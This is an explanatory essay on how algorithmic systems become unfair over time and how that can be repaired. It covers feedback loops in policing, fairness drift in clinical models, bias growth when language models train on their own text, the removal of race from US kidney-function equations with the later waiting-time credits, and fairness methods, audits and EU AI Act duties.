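American opinion is still divided. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes forecasting places as promising if agencies confirm that the tools work and add safeguards. Some systems now assess people rather than places. In September, Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any particular crime. With burglary, residents' reports provide a check on police data. If the results of these stops become training data, that check will be missing, because nobody will report the drivers whom the police left alone.

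### When the world changes instead

A deployed model can also become less fair without influencing anything. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a paper on clinical AI, calls a change in performance that differs between groups "fairness drift". In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked it across 1.7 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models were built for the study and were not used to guide care, so they did not cause any of the changes over those years.

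All three models became less accurate, and the accuracy gap between women and men widened in each. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Its predicted risks stayed about as reliable for women but became less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Fairness seemed to improve on this measure, even though the predictions had not become more reliable for either group.

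Davis and colleagues also tested the usual remedy. Whenever predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients, an automatic procedure adjusted the model using recent cases. This brought the accuracy gap between the sexes nearly back to its original size for readmission and partly back for death, but made no difference for pneumonia. The updates improved the pneumonia model for both Black and white patients but left the new gap between them. Some updates also helped men more than women, which isn't surprising when 91% of the patients are men and the procedure monitors only the overall error.

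Drift and feedback loops can both produce a gap that widens after launch, but they need different remedies. Retraining on recent data is the natural remedy for drift, provided somebody checks the effect on each group. In a feedback loop, recent data is the part that the model has distorted most, so a police force that retrained its software every night to keep it current would speed up the loop. To tell the two apart, a team needs some outcomes from cases that the model did not select, like the random audits that the IRS uses, and it has to arrange for these before launch. The law increasingly requires monitoring, as a later section explains.

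### Models that learn from models

Language models have made a newer kind of loop possible, because much of the text they learn from comes from the web, and they write a growing share of that text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, reproduced this loop on a small scale with short professional biographies, which they used because a model can easily pick up the idea that nurses are women and engineers are men.

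They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round, and this process was repeated five times. In one arrangement, each round continued from the previous round's model. In the other, each round went back to the earlier starting model and used only the new text. The model wrote either by completing the opening words of a real biography ("seeded") or by imitating three examples ("few-shot").

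After each round, Proskurina and colleagues asked the model to identify the professions in real biographies it hadn't seen, and measured the gap in its success rate between men and women in the same profession. The table shows this gap, followed in brackets by the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Round | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
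| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) |
| 1 | 15.8 (42.0) | 16.4 (40.6) | 17.5 (42.2) | 16.4 (41.5) |
| 2 | 15.4 (39.5) | 18.8 (38.8) | 17.4 (40.3) | 16.4 (40.7) |
| 5 | 19.4 (32.1) | 13.5 (24.6) | 17.9 (39.1) | 18.9 (37.3) |

In the first round, the gap widened in all four arrangements while general knowledge hardly changed, which supports the paper's main claim that bias grows before the model visibly breaks down. The direction of the change also fits a feedback loop. In the continued, seeded arrangement, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so it was exaggerating associations it already had. The size of the early change is less certain, because the gap sometimes jumps by four points between rounds.

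Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Proskurina and colleagues stress that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving while fairness got worse. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which is easier to predict if the previous round's model generated much of it.

They also conclude that restarting partly protects against the problem. This held for the seeded text, where the gap peaked at 18.3 with restarts and 20.4 without, but with few-shot text the restarted model finished with the wider gap. The continued model's gap had returned almost to its starting point by round five, but by then its MMLU score had fallen to about chance and it had become worse at identifying professions in general. Bias can shrink because a model has become worse overall, and a team that tracked only the gap would have mistaken this decline for a recovery.

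The experiment tested one kind of bias with one dataset and a model that is tiny by current standards, and it didn't filter the model's output. Developers of large models can select their training text and mix in human writing. Earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues review found that keeping enough human text can prevent or slow the general decline in quality. Human text plausibly works like residents' reports in the urn model, by adding information that the language model didn't produce.

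*Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes methods that constrain a generator to turn unfair real data into fair synthetic data that others can use for training. This breaks the feedback loop, but it has the same weakness as reweighting in Amsterdam. A police force could generate records in which two neighbourhoods have equal crime, and the gap would disappear whether it came from differences in patrols or in burglaries. To find out which, the force would need a count of crime that doesn't depend on its own officers, such as a survey that asks residents about crimes they have experienced.

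## The kidney-function equation: correcting a formula after decades of use

Correcting a crime forecast would not undo the stops and arrests that earlier forecasts led to. The American organ transplant system has tried to undo this kind of harm, after doctors spent more than two decades estimating kidney function with formulas that treated Black patients differently. The formulas are simple regression equations, not machine-learning systems, but they are a useful comparison because researchers have measured what the repair achieved.

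### An estimate of 18 that became 20.9

Doctors use the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) to describe how well kidneys filter blood. It is given in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they inject a tracer and take timed samples of blood and urine. This is slow and costly, so they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. Creatinine is an imperfect proxy because its level also depends on muscle, diet and some medicines.

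Levey, Stevens and colleagues (2009), in *A new equation to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, combined creatinine with age, sex and race. For a man whose creatinine is above 79.6 micromoles per litre, their formula is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/79.6)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if he is Black.

A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 308 has an estimated GFR of 18. A Black man of the same age with the same blood test has an estimate of 18 × 1.159, or 20.9.

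That difference matters because adults on the kidney transplant list start to gain waiting time when their GFR is 20 or less, or from their first day of regular dialysis if that came earlier. Howell (2023) quotes this national rule in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*. Only the white man qualifies under it, and waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney.

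The Black man has to wait until his estimate without the multiplier falls to 20/1.159, or 17.3. If his kidney function falls by 3 a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 11 months. If it falls by 1.5 a year, the drop takes 22 months, so the multiplier caused the longest delays for people whose disease progressed slowly.

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) calculated the delay from the records of 1,658 Black patients with kidney disease. The median time from joining the study to an estimated filtration rate below 20 was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it.

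### Why researchers included race

Race was in the formula because researchers had considered it from the start. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race term to a 1999 equation, whose developers tested more than a dozen possible inputs on 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black. In the larger 2009 dataset, Black participants' measured kidney function was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, and the multiplier of 1.159 comes from that difference.

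Without the race multiplier, the equation would have underestimated Black participants' kidney function on average. A team that compared the estimates with measured function would have found this gap between the groups and could have closed it by adding the multiplier. People also saw the 1999 equation as an advance in equity, because its best-known predecessor was based on data from 249 Canadian men whose race was not described.

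This complicates the claim that early attention to fairness is enough. The researchers considered group differences while building the formula and, unlike Amsterdam or the makers of the health-care cost algorithm, had direct measurements of what they wanted to estimate. But they didn't establish why creatinine differed. The 1999 paper suggested that Black people have more muscle on average, citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues criticise for unrepresentative samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. The formula therefore used race as a proxy for causes that nobody had measured, much as the health-care algorithm used spending as a proxy for illness.

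The samples had other weaknesses. In the 1999 study, staff decided who was Black, probably by looking at skin colour. Many of the Black participants in the 2009 data came from a study of people with high blood pressure that excluded diabetics, and nearly half of that study's participants had incomes below $15,000. The multiplier also worked badly in several African countries and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent in Europe. These results are hard to explain if the multiplier reflects a biological trait that Black people share.

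### The argument over removing it

Zelnick and colleagues also had direct measurements of kidney function for 311 of the Black patients. The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below measured function, with the multiplier and with it simply removed.

| Measured GFR | Error with the multiplier | Error without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to under 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to under 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
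| 25 to under 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to under 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to under 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to under 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

Near the transplant threshold, the multiplier made estimates about five points too high, and removing it eliminated most of that error. At 40 to 45, the multiplier was almost exactly right. So a term that improves the average fit can still cause harm at the value a rule uses as its cutoff.

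Part of this pattern is statistical, though, because any imprecise estimate tends to be too high among people selected for a low measured value. This makes the lower set of estimates look better at that end of the table. Some evidence also supports keeping race. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024), a review, Hsu and colleagues found that creatinine equations without race were more biased and less accurate, even after allowing for other influences on creatinine. Race was not associated with accuracy in equations that used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. But in Zelnick and colleagues' patients, the cystatin C equation overestimated kidney function by 5.6 on average, more than the creatinine equation with the multiplier.

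Doctors also use these estimates for more than transplants. People who wanted to keep the multiplier worried that lower estimates would lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy or deny them metformin, a diabetes drug, and might exclude them from clinical trials. Opponents of the multiplier pointed to delayed referrals and transplants, and asked which estimate should apply to multiracial patients. Bragg-Gresham and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, calculated that removing the multiplier would classify another 981,038 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the rate from 5.8% to 10.4%.

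Two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which compared 26 approaches over ten months. In 2021 it recommended a new equation from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They had refitted the formula to the 2009 data without race, which gives a compromise between Black people and others. According to *Cystatin C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the new equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it in others. European laboratory specialists instead kept the 2009 equation but stopped reporting separate values for Black people.

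The 2021 equation brings back some of the gap in average error that the multiplier was meant to remove. That seems acceptable for the transplant list, where an estimate that is slightly too low starts someone's waiting-time credit a little early and one that is too high can delay it by months. It is harder to justify for drug doses, where an error in either direction can hurt the patient. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C tests, especially when a doctor doubts the creatinine result.

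### Why a new formula did not undo the delay

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the ban with the two years after.

| Black patients | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
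| Qualified for waiting time through dialysis | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Transplants that took place before dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |

The changes are in the direction the network wanted, but Li can't attribute them to the formula alone, because the order to correct waiting times took effect during the second period. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but they also fell in every other group.

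*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did nothing for Black patients already on the list. By then the old estimates had affected many decisions. A high estimate could delay diagnosis and then referral to a specialist. The network suggests that doctors start discussing transplants and living donors when GFR falls below 30. For a patient whose GFR fell by 3 a year, the multiplier delayed that conversation by about 16 months. Registration also came later, and the hospital recorded the date waiting time began.

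Someone who qualified 11 months late in 2018 was still 11 months behind in 2022, even if every later blood test had used a better formula, because the transplant system kept using the recorded date. The delay persisted without the kind of feedback loop seen in predictive policing, since nobody used the waiting list to fit the equation.

### The order to recalculate waiting times

Replacing a formula protects future patients but does not undo the delays that the old one caused. A better target for the health-care cost algorithm, for example, would not by itself have made up for the care that patients had already missed. For kidney patients, the OPTN board addressed the earlier delays in December 2022, when it unanimously approved an order to correct waiting times. The order took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates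 affected by race-based calculation*.

Every kidney transplant programme had until 3 January 2024 to review its list and apply for waiting-time credit for affected Black candidates. It also had to write to all its candidates, regardless of race, before and after the review. The original proposal seems to have made the review voluntary. In the public comments on OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), UC San Diego's transplant centre urged OPTN to require it. Programmes must still check newly registered patients, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains.

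According to Lyden, Miller and colleagues in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, a hospital must find, as proof, an old test result showing that the patient's estimate was above 20 with race in the formula and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test.

This is possible because the formula is simple and the network can restore waiting time. Laboratories also used to print two estimates on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so the record often includes the result the other formula would have given. To do the same for a model with hundreds of inputs, an organisation would need to have saved each person's inputs at the time.

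But with the 2009 multiplier, a test counts as proof only if its race-free estimate is between 17.3 and 20. A patient whose estimate falls by 3 a year spends 11 months in that narrow range, while one whose estimate falls by 10 a year passes through it in about three months and may not have a blood test in that time.

Ordinarily, people who haven't started dialysis get no credit for time before they registered. The credit is also generous, then, in backdating to an old blood test, which in effect assumes that the hospital would have registered the patient at once. That probably wouldn't have happened in every case, but the multiplier could have caused many other delays earlier in the patient's care, so giving patients the benefit of the doubt seems reasonable.

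### What the credits achieved

Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues published the main national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that they studied 181,314 adults on the waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit. The median credit was 1.7 years and the average was 2.4 years, for a total of 51,061 years.

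The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the transplant rate before a policy begins and another to the rate afterwards, then measures any jump between them. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for other candidates showed no significant jump and then fell at the same pace, so the later decline probably does not mean that the policy's effect was wearing off.

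Because every hospital had to follow the order, the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. The ban on race-based formulas had also come only six months earlier. The credits arrived gradually. Howell found that by July 2023 the network had processed 6,103 of them, but only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that their review was complete. Describing the change as a sudden jump in January 2023 therefore simplifies what happened.

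Two other results make it more likely that the credits caused the increase. First, the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, but the rate from living donors didn't change significantly. The credits wouldn't be expected to affect living donations, which usually go to a particular person regardless of their place on the list. Second, Lyden and colleagues compared Black candidates with other candidates who had similar characteristics and had waited as long. Over the 14 months after the order took effect, the rate of deceased-donor transplants rose only for the Black candidates.

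The effect on other candidates is less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes a commentary in which L. Ebony Boulware, a co-author of the Mohottige review, says the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. But the confidence interval for other candidates runs from a fall of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. They outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so a fall of 1.8 would offset about three-quarters of the extra transplants that Black candidates received. The total number of transplants was growing, which eased competition, but each kidney can still go to only one person. If the old waiting times were wrong, some loss for people who had benefited from them would not by itself be unfair.

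The evidence on survival is weaker still. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in how deaths changed after the order, but most people with credits were still waiting for a transplant when the study ended in March 2024. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney. Some of them would have received one without the policy, so this total doesn't measure the policy's effect.

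### People the credits could not reach

Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit in the year after the order (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). The other listings include candidates who had nothing to reclaim, for example because their kidneys failed so suddenly that the formula never delayed them, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of eligible patients missed out. Nobody knows how many were eligible, because hospitals can only find out from old test results, which are often missing.

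*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to 274 Black patients whose records a large Chicago transplant centre had to review.

| Outcome | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Received credit | 109 |
| No suitable old test result found | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

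The 274 patients whom Obayemi and colleagues call eligible were the Black patients whose names the network had sent for review, and some may never have qualified for credit. At two other hospitals, the shares that received credit were 26% and 54%. Such differences could reflect the patients or how thoroughly each hospital searched for old results. Some hospitals asked patients and their other doctors to look for them, while the Chicago centre searched its own electronic records.

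Those results may be in an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory in another state. Schold points out that people with better access to care probably had more tests and so more proof. The repair may therefore have worked least well for Black patients who had received the least care. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports that some clinics and health systems had erased old estimates calculated with race. Removing those numbers destroyed evidence that patients needed to claim their lost time, though it may have seemed like part of the correction.

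A credit can't help someone who has died or give back the years that a transplant recipient spent on dialysis. The delays were also dangerous. Obayemi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 41% of people on haemodialysis, the main form of dialysis, survive for five years.

The order also covers only people on the transplant list, so it does not help those who were never referred because of the old estimates. According to earlier studies that Obayemi and colleagues cite, about 70,000 Black Americans could benefit from the new formula. Pranav Garimella, a kidney specialist and chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told ConsultantLive for *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* that getting onto the list "remains the challenge". Patients referred now can still claim the lost time, but only if they have a record of an old blood test from the right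 few months.

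## Ethics work at every stage: methods, legal duties and evidence

Kidney patients could reclaim lost waiting time because laboratories had printed two estimates on the same report. Few machine-learning projects leave such a useful record. Three methods try to change that by getting teams to question their decisions while they can still act on the answers, and usually to write those answers down.

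A hypothetical hospital can show how the methods differ. Patients miss about 15% of its outpatient appointments. A manager wants a model that predicts who will miss their next appointment, so that clerks can book a second patient into the same slot.

### An ethicist in the team

In "embedded ethics", an ethicist or social scientist works alongside the developers throughout a project instead of reviewing it from outside at the beginning or end. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argue for this approach using the example of EuCanImage, a European project to build a platform for cancer images. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 13 developers, clinicians and patient representatives. They argue that general principles such as fairness are of little use without attention to the setting, partly because professions want different things from the same system. In one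 study they review, technical staff most valued being able to trace how a model was built, while clinicians most valued explanations. Cano Abadía and Goisauf say they don't aim to prove that embedding is the only solution.

Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, describe ethicists and computer scientists working on a model that warns when an intensive-care patient's circulation may fail within 12 hours. The records didn't show when circulation had failed, so the team used a proxy that clinicians had approved: blood lactate above 2 millimoles per litre and average arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury. While looking for possible bias, they realised that the proxy might be misleading for neurological patients, whose doctors use drugs to keep their blood pressure higher. They concluded that they had to compare the model's performance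 for patients admitted for different reasons.

Embedding should produce more findings like this one. But if that comparison uses the proxy as the truth, it can miss the error that prompted it, as error rates did for the health-care cost algorithm. Somebody would also have to check a sample of neurological patients without relying on the proxy.

The hospital's ethicist would first ask what happens to a patient whom the model flags. Under the manager's plan, a patient flagged by mistake would arrive to find the slot double-booked. If the hospital instead used the flags to offer a phone call and a lift, the same mistake would lead only to an unneeded call. She might also ask whether texting every patient would fill as many slots as using a model. While the team collected data, she would sit with the receptionists and learn that the cancellation line works only in English. Some patients who need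 an interpreter try to cancel and fail, so the hospital records them as having missed the appointment.

Hoche and colleagues recommend that the team state its goal before trying to make the model fairer. Suppose the hospital chooses to offer lifts. Among patients who would otherwise miss an appointment, the model finds 70% of English speakers but only 50% of those who need an interpreter. One repair would change these figures to 60% and 58%, and another would change them to 75% and 62%. An egalitarian goal, making the gap as small as possible, favours the first repair. A "maximin" goal, doing the best for the worst-off group, favours the second. Maximin is clearly better here because both groups gain.

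After launch, the ethicist watches how clerks use the scores. They may trust the model too much (automation bias) or ignore it (dismissal bias), and either habit could hurt some patients more than others. Offering lifts also makes the model's accuracy harder to monitor. A patient who accepts a lift and turns up will look like a false alarm, so the model will seem to get worse as the offers succeed. To measure its accuracy properly, the hospital would have to leave some flagged patients without an offer, and somebody must decide whether that is acceptable. When the hospital retires the model, the ethicist checks that the old scores are also removed from patients' files, so that clerks don't keep treating them as unreliable.

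### Claims with evidence attached

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each part of the argument. Developers of safety-critical systems often have to write one to show that their product is safe. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fairness. The argument starts with the claim that the system is fair and breaks it into increasingly specific claims, until a document, measurement or record can support each one directly. The paper spreads these claims over 12 stages, from project planning to the decision to update or withdraw the system.

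The hospital's case might look like this, with some stages merged.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and problem formulation | A flag leads to an offer of help, never to a double booking | Signed policy; minutes of meetings with patients who have missed appointments |
| Data collection and analysis | "Missed" means the patient neither came nor tried to cancel | A check of 300 records against phone logs |
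| Data preparation and training | A gap in someone's record doesn't make an offer of help less likely | Results from two ways of filling the gaps |
| Testing and documentation | The model finds likely absences about equally well for patients who need an interpreter | Results on checked records, with margins of error |
| Implementation and staff training | Clerks know what a score means and may overrule it | Training materials; a log of overruled scores |
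| Use and monitoring | A named manager reviews the results for each group every quarter | Dated reports; hours set aside for the work |
| Updating or retirement | The hospital will switch the model off if the offers stop reducing absences | The agreed threshold; the name of the person who can act on it |

Kaas and colleagues try the method on a model that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers had narrowed 476,000 patient records to 42,000 and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. They chose their algorithms because these were common in diabetes research, and their performance measures because they were the software package's defaults. Kaas and colleagues want the developers to justify each choice, though they see nothing unfair in a popular algorithm or a default measure. An empty evidence column makes it easy to see when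 a justification is missing.

They also ask whether a system is fair to the staff. A doctor who works with a model may take the blame when it is wrong, and whoever works nearest to it may have to monitor it. At the hospital, that would be the receptionists, who would also have to deal with the patients if the manager went back to double booking.

The weakness of an assurance case is that its author chooses the claims as well as the evidence. The makers of the health-care cost algorithm could have truthfully claimed, with excellent data, that it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. A reviewer would have had to notice that they had not claimed that spending reflects patients' need for care. Kaas and colleagues offer a map of claims to consider, which would help reveal such gaps, but they call it a proof of concept. They don't test whether teams that write assurance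 cases build fairer systems.

### From a disparity back to its cause

In the pipeline-aware approach of Black and colleagues, a team starts with a disparity and looks for the decision that caused it. The team lists the choices it made at every stage and picks out those that could plausibly explain the gap. It then changes one of those choices, retrains the model and measures the disparity again. It repeats this until the result is acceptable, and keeps testing after launch.

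Suppose the hospital had gone ahead with double booking. Among patients who do attend, the model wrongly flags 20% of those who need an interpreter and 8% of everyone else. A data scientist tries three changes, with these hypothetical results.

| Change | Wrongly flagged: needs an interpreter | Wrongly flagged: others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| Leave out distance from the hospital | 19% | 8% |
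| Add more patients who need an interpreter | 18% | 8% |
| Correct the failed cancellations recorded as missed | 11% | 8% |

Most of the gap comes from the labels. The hospital should therefore repair its records and its phone line, which would help patients even if it never used the model again. Reweighting the data, as Amsterdam did, might have closed the same gap without anyone learning about the phone line. The comparison is valid only if every version is tested on the same patients, with outcomes that somebody has checked. The corrected model could look like the worst of the four if it were judged by the uncorrected records.

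The list of choices should include those people made before and after building the model. Double booking is a choice about the task, and offering lifts instead would make the remaining false alarms much less harmful. If the gap grew after launch, the team would also ask whether clerks double-book some flagged patients more readily than others. If no change narrowed the gap enough, the hospital would have good grounds to retire the model.

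Black and colleagues also see a legal advantage for American companies in searching for causes. Many standard fairness techniques use race or sex to adjust a model or its thresholds, which may itself break discrimination law. A team that searches for causes can use race to compare several finished models without building it into any of them.

Their example is Upstart, an online lender. In 2020 Upstart, the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate Upstart's lending model, because the NAACP was worried about its use of education data such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the shares of Black and white applicants the model selected. They then trained models on different combinations of inputs and found a less discriminatory model, though it was somewhat less accurate. By the time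 they finished, Upstart had already updated its own model.

A blind search like this quickly becomes unmanageable. With 20 inputs, it has more than a million possible combinations to cover, and it still addresses only one stage of the project. Black and colleagues think that better tools for locating the cause might have led to a fairer model sooner. That is plausible, but nobody has tried such tools on Upstart's model.

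Guessing the cause is also difficult. Black and colleagues describe an exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm, the students chose a field and had 30 minutes to explain a harm and suggest a remedy. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. A group working on child welfare suggested that a tool harmed Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, though this could not plausibly have caused the disparity. Members of another group couldn't agree whether their model should predict who *should* receive an organ transplant or who *would*. The exercise was short, and a team that knows its own system may do better, but a lecture about the lifecycle was evidently not enough for these students.

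### A repeated final check and a duty for life

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and they must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

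The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to ask whether the tool measures the ability to do the job. The audit is a final check that employers repeat every year.

Many employers seem not to do even this much, at least not in public. In their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The others have not necessarily broken the law, because some don't use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law's definition.

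In December 2025, the state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that publishes nothing is therefore less likely to get caught than one that publishes a flawed audit.

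The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could be more informative than the enforcement figures, which don't show whether any audit led an employer to change a tool.

The EU AI Act sets duties for the whole life of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. A company that hires in both New York and Paris might have to follow both the Act and New York's law for the same tool. Four of the Act's articles matter most for fairness over a system's life.

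| Article | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, act on them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand |
| 10, data | Document where the data came from and what it is supposed to measure, and look for biases and gaps |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and limit feedback loops if it goes on learning |
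| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan |

Article 9, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, calls for a "continuous iterative process". The provider must also use what it learns from monitoring under Article 72 to reassess risks under Article 9.

Article 10 comes closest to regulating the choice of target. A provider that used spending to represent medical need would have to write that assumption down, and an assessor could then object. The requirement to set thresholds before testing would also have forced Amsterdam to decide earlier how much evidence of fairness was enough. But none of the four articles requires a provider to let affected people help choose the task.

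Providers don't have to comply with these duties yet, because an amending law postponed them. The European Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A grace period also covers some systems already on the market by then, although the earlier cases suggest that systems in use can be especially hard to correct.

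The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, only three months before the first providers need such a plan.

One reason teams check fairness late is that they often don't know who belongs to which group. The amendments also address this problem. A new Article 4a, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets more organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data won't work, and they must protect the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

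The hospital's model might not count as high-risk, since it helps schedule appointments and doesn't decide who is entitled to care. In that case, the hospital could use patients' ethnicity to check the model under those conditions, but the four articles would not require it to check anything.

### Testing the data before the model

Better evidence on timing would come from comparing early checks with late ones. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, did this for one simple kind of check. Before training, they measured the gap between two groups in the recorded outcomes. After training, they measured the same gap in the model's predictions. In symbols, the two gaps are

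- before training: P(*Y* = 1 | group B) − P(*Y* = 1 | group A)
- after training: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | group B) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | group A).

They also tried a version that divides the two rates instead of subtracting them. The experiment used four kinds of model and five public datasets, including familiar ones on income, German credit and reoffending. Some datasets record two characteristics, such as race and sex, which made eight comparisons between groups and 32 combinations of model and comparison. Shome and colleagues ran each combination 50 times on reshuffled data, for 1,600 runs in all, and checked whether the two gaps rose and fell together.

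Bias in the data and bias in the model mostly moved together when each model trained on a random 60% of the available training data, which made the data differ more from run to run. With the full training data, the relationship largely disappeared. Shome and colleagues infer that models with more data can overcome some of its bias. The result may be partly because large samples from the same dataset overlap so much that the gap in the data hardly changes between runs, leaving too little variation to show a relationship. When the researchers varied the number of inputs instead, they found no clear relationship, because the test on the data ignores every input except group membership.

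They are also wrong, even by their own measure, to assert that a model can't be biased against a group if its training data isn't. Suppose 30% of the hospital's long-standing patients and 30% of its new patients miss appointments, so the gap in the data is zero. The model has years of history for the long-standing patients and predicts their absences perfectly, so it flags 30% of them. It has no useful information about new patients, so it gives each of them a 30% risk and, with a threshold of 50%, flags none. The gap in the predictions is therefore 30 percentage points. If the hospital offers lifts to the patients it flags, new patients get no help.

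An early test of the data is therefore a useful warning, especially when a new batch differs from the last, but a team still has to test the model. Neither test checks whether the label is sound. At the hospital, both would show that patients who need an interpreter miss more appointments, but they would not reveal the problem with the phone line.

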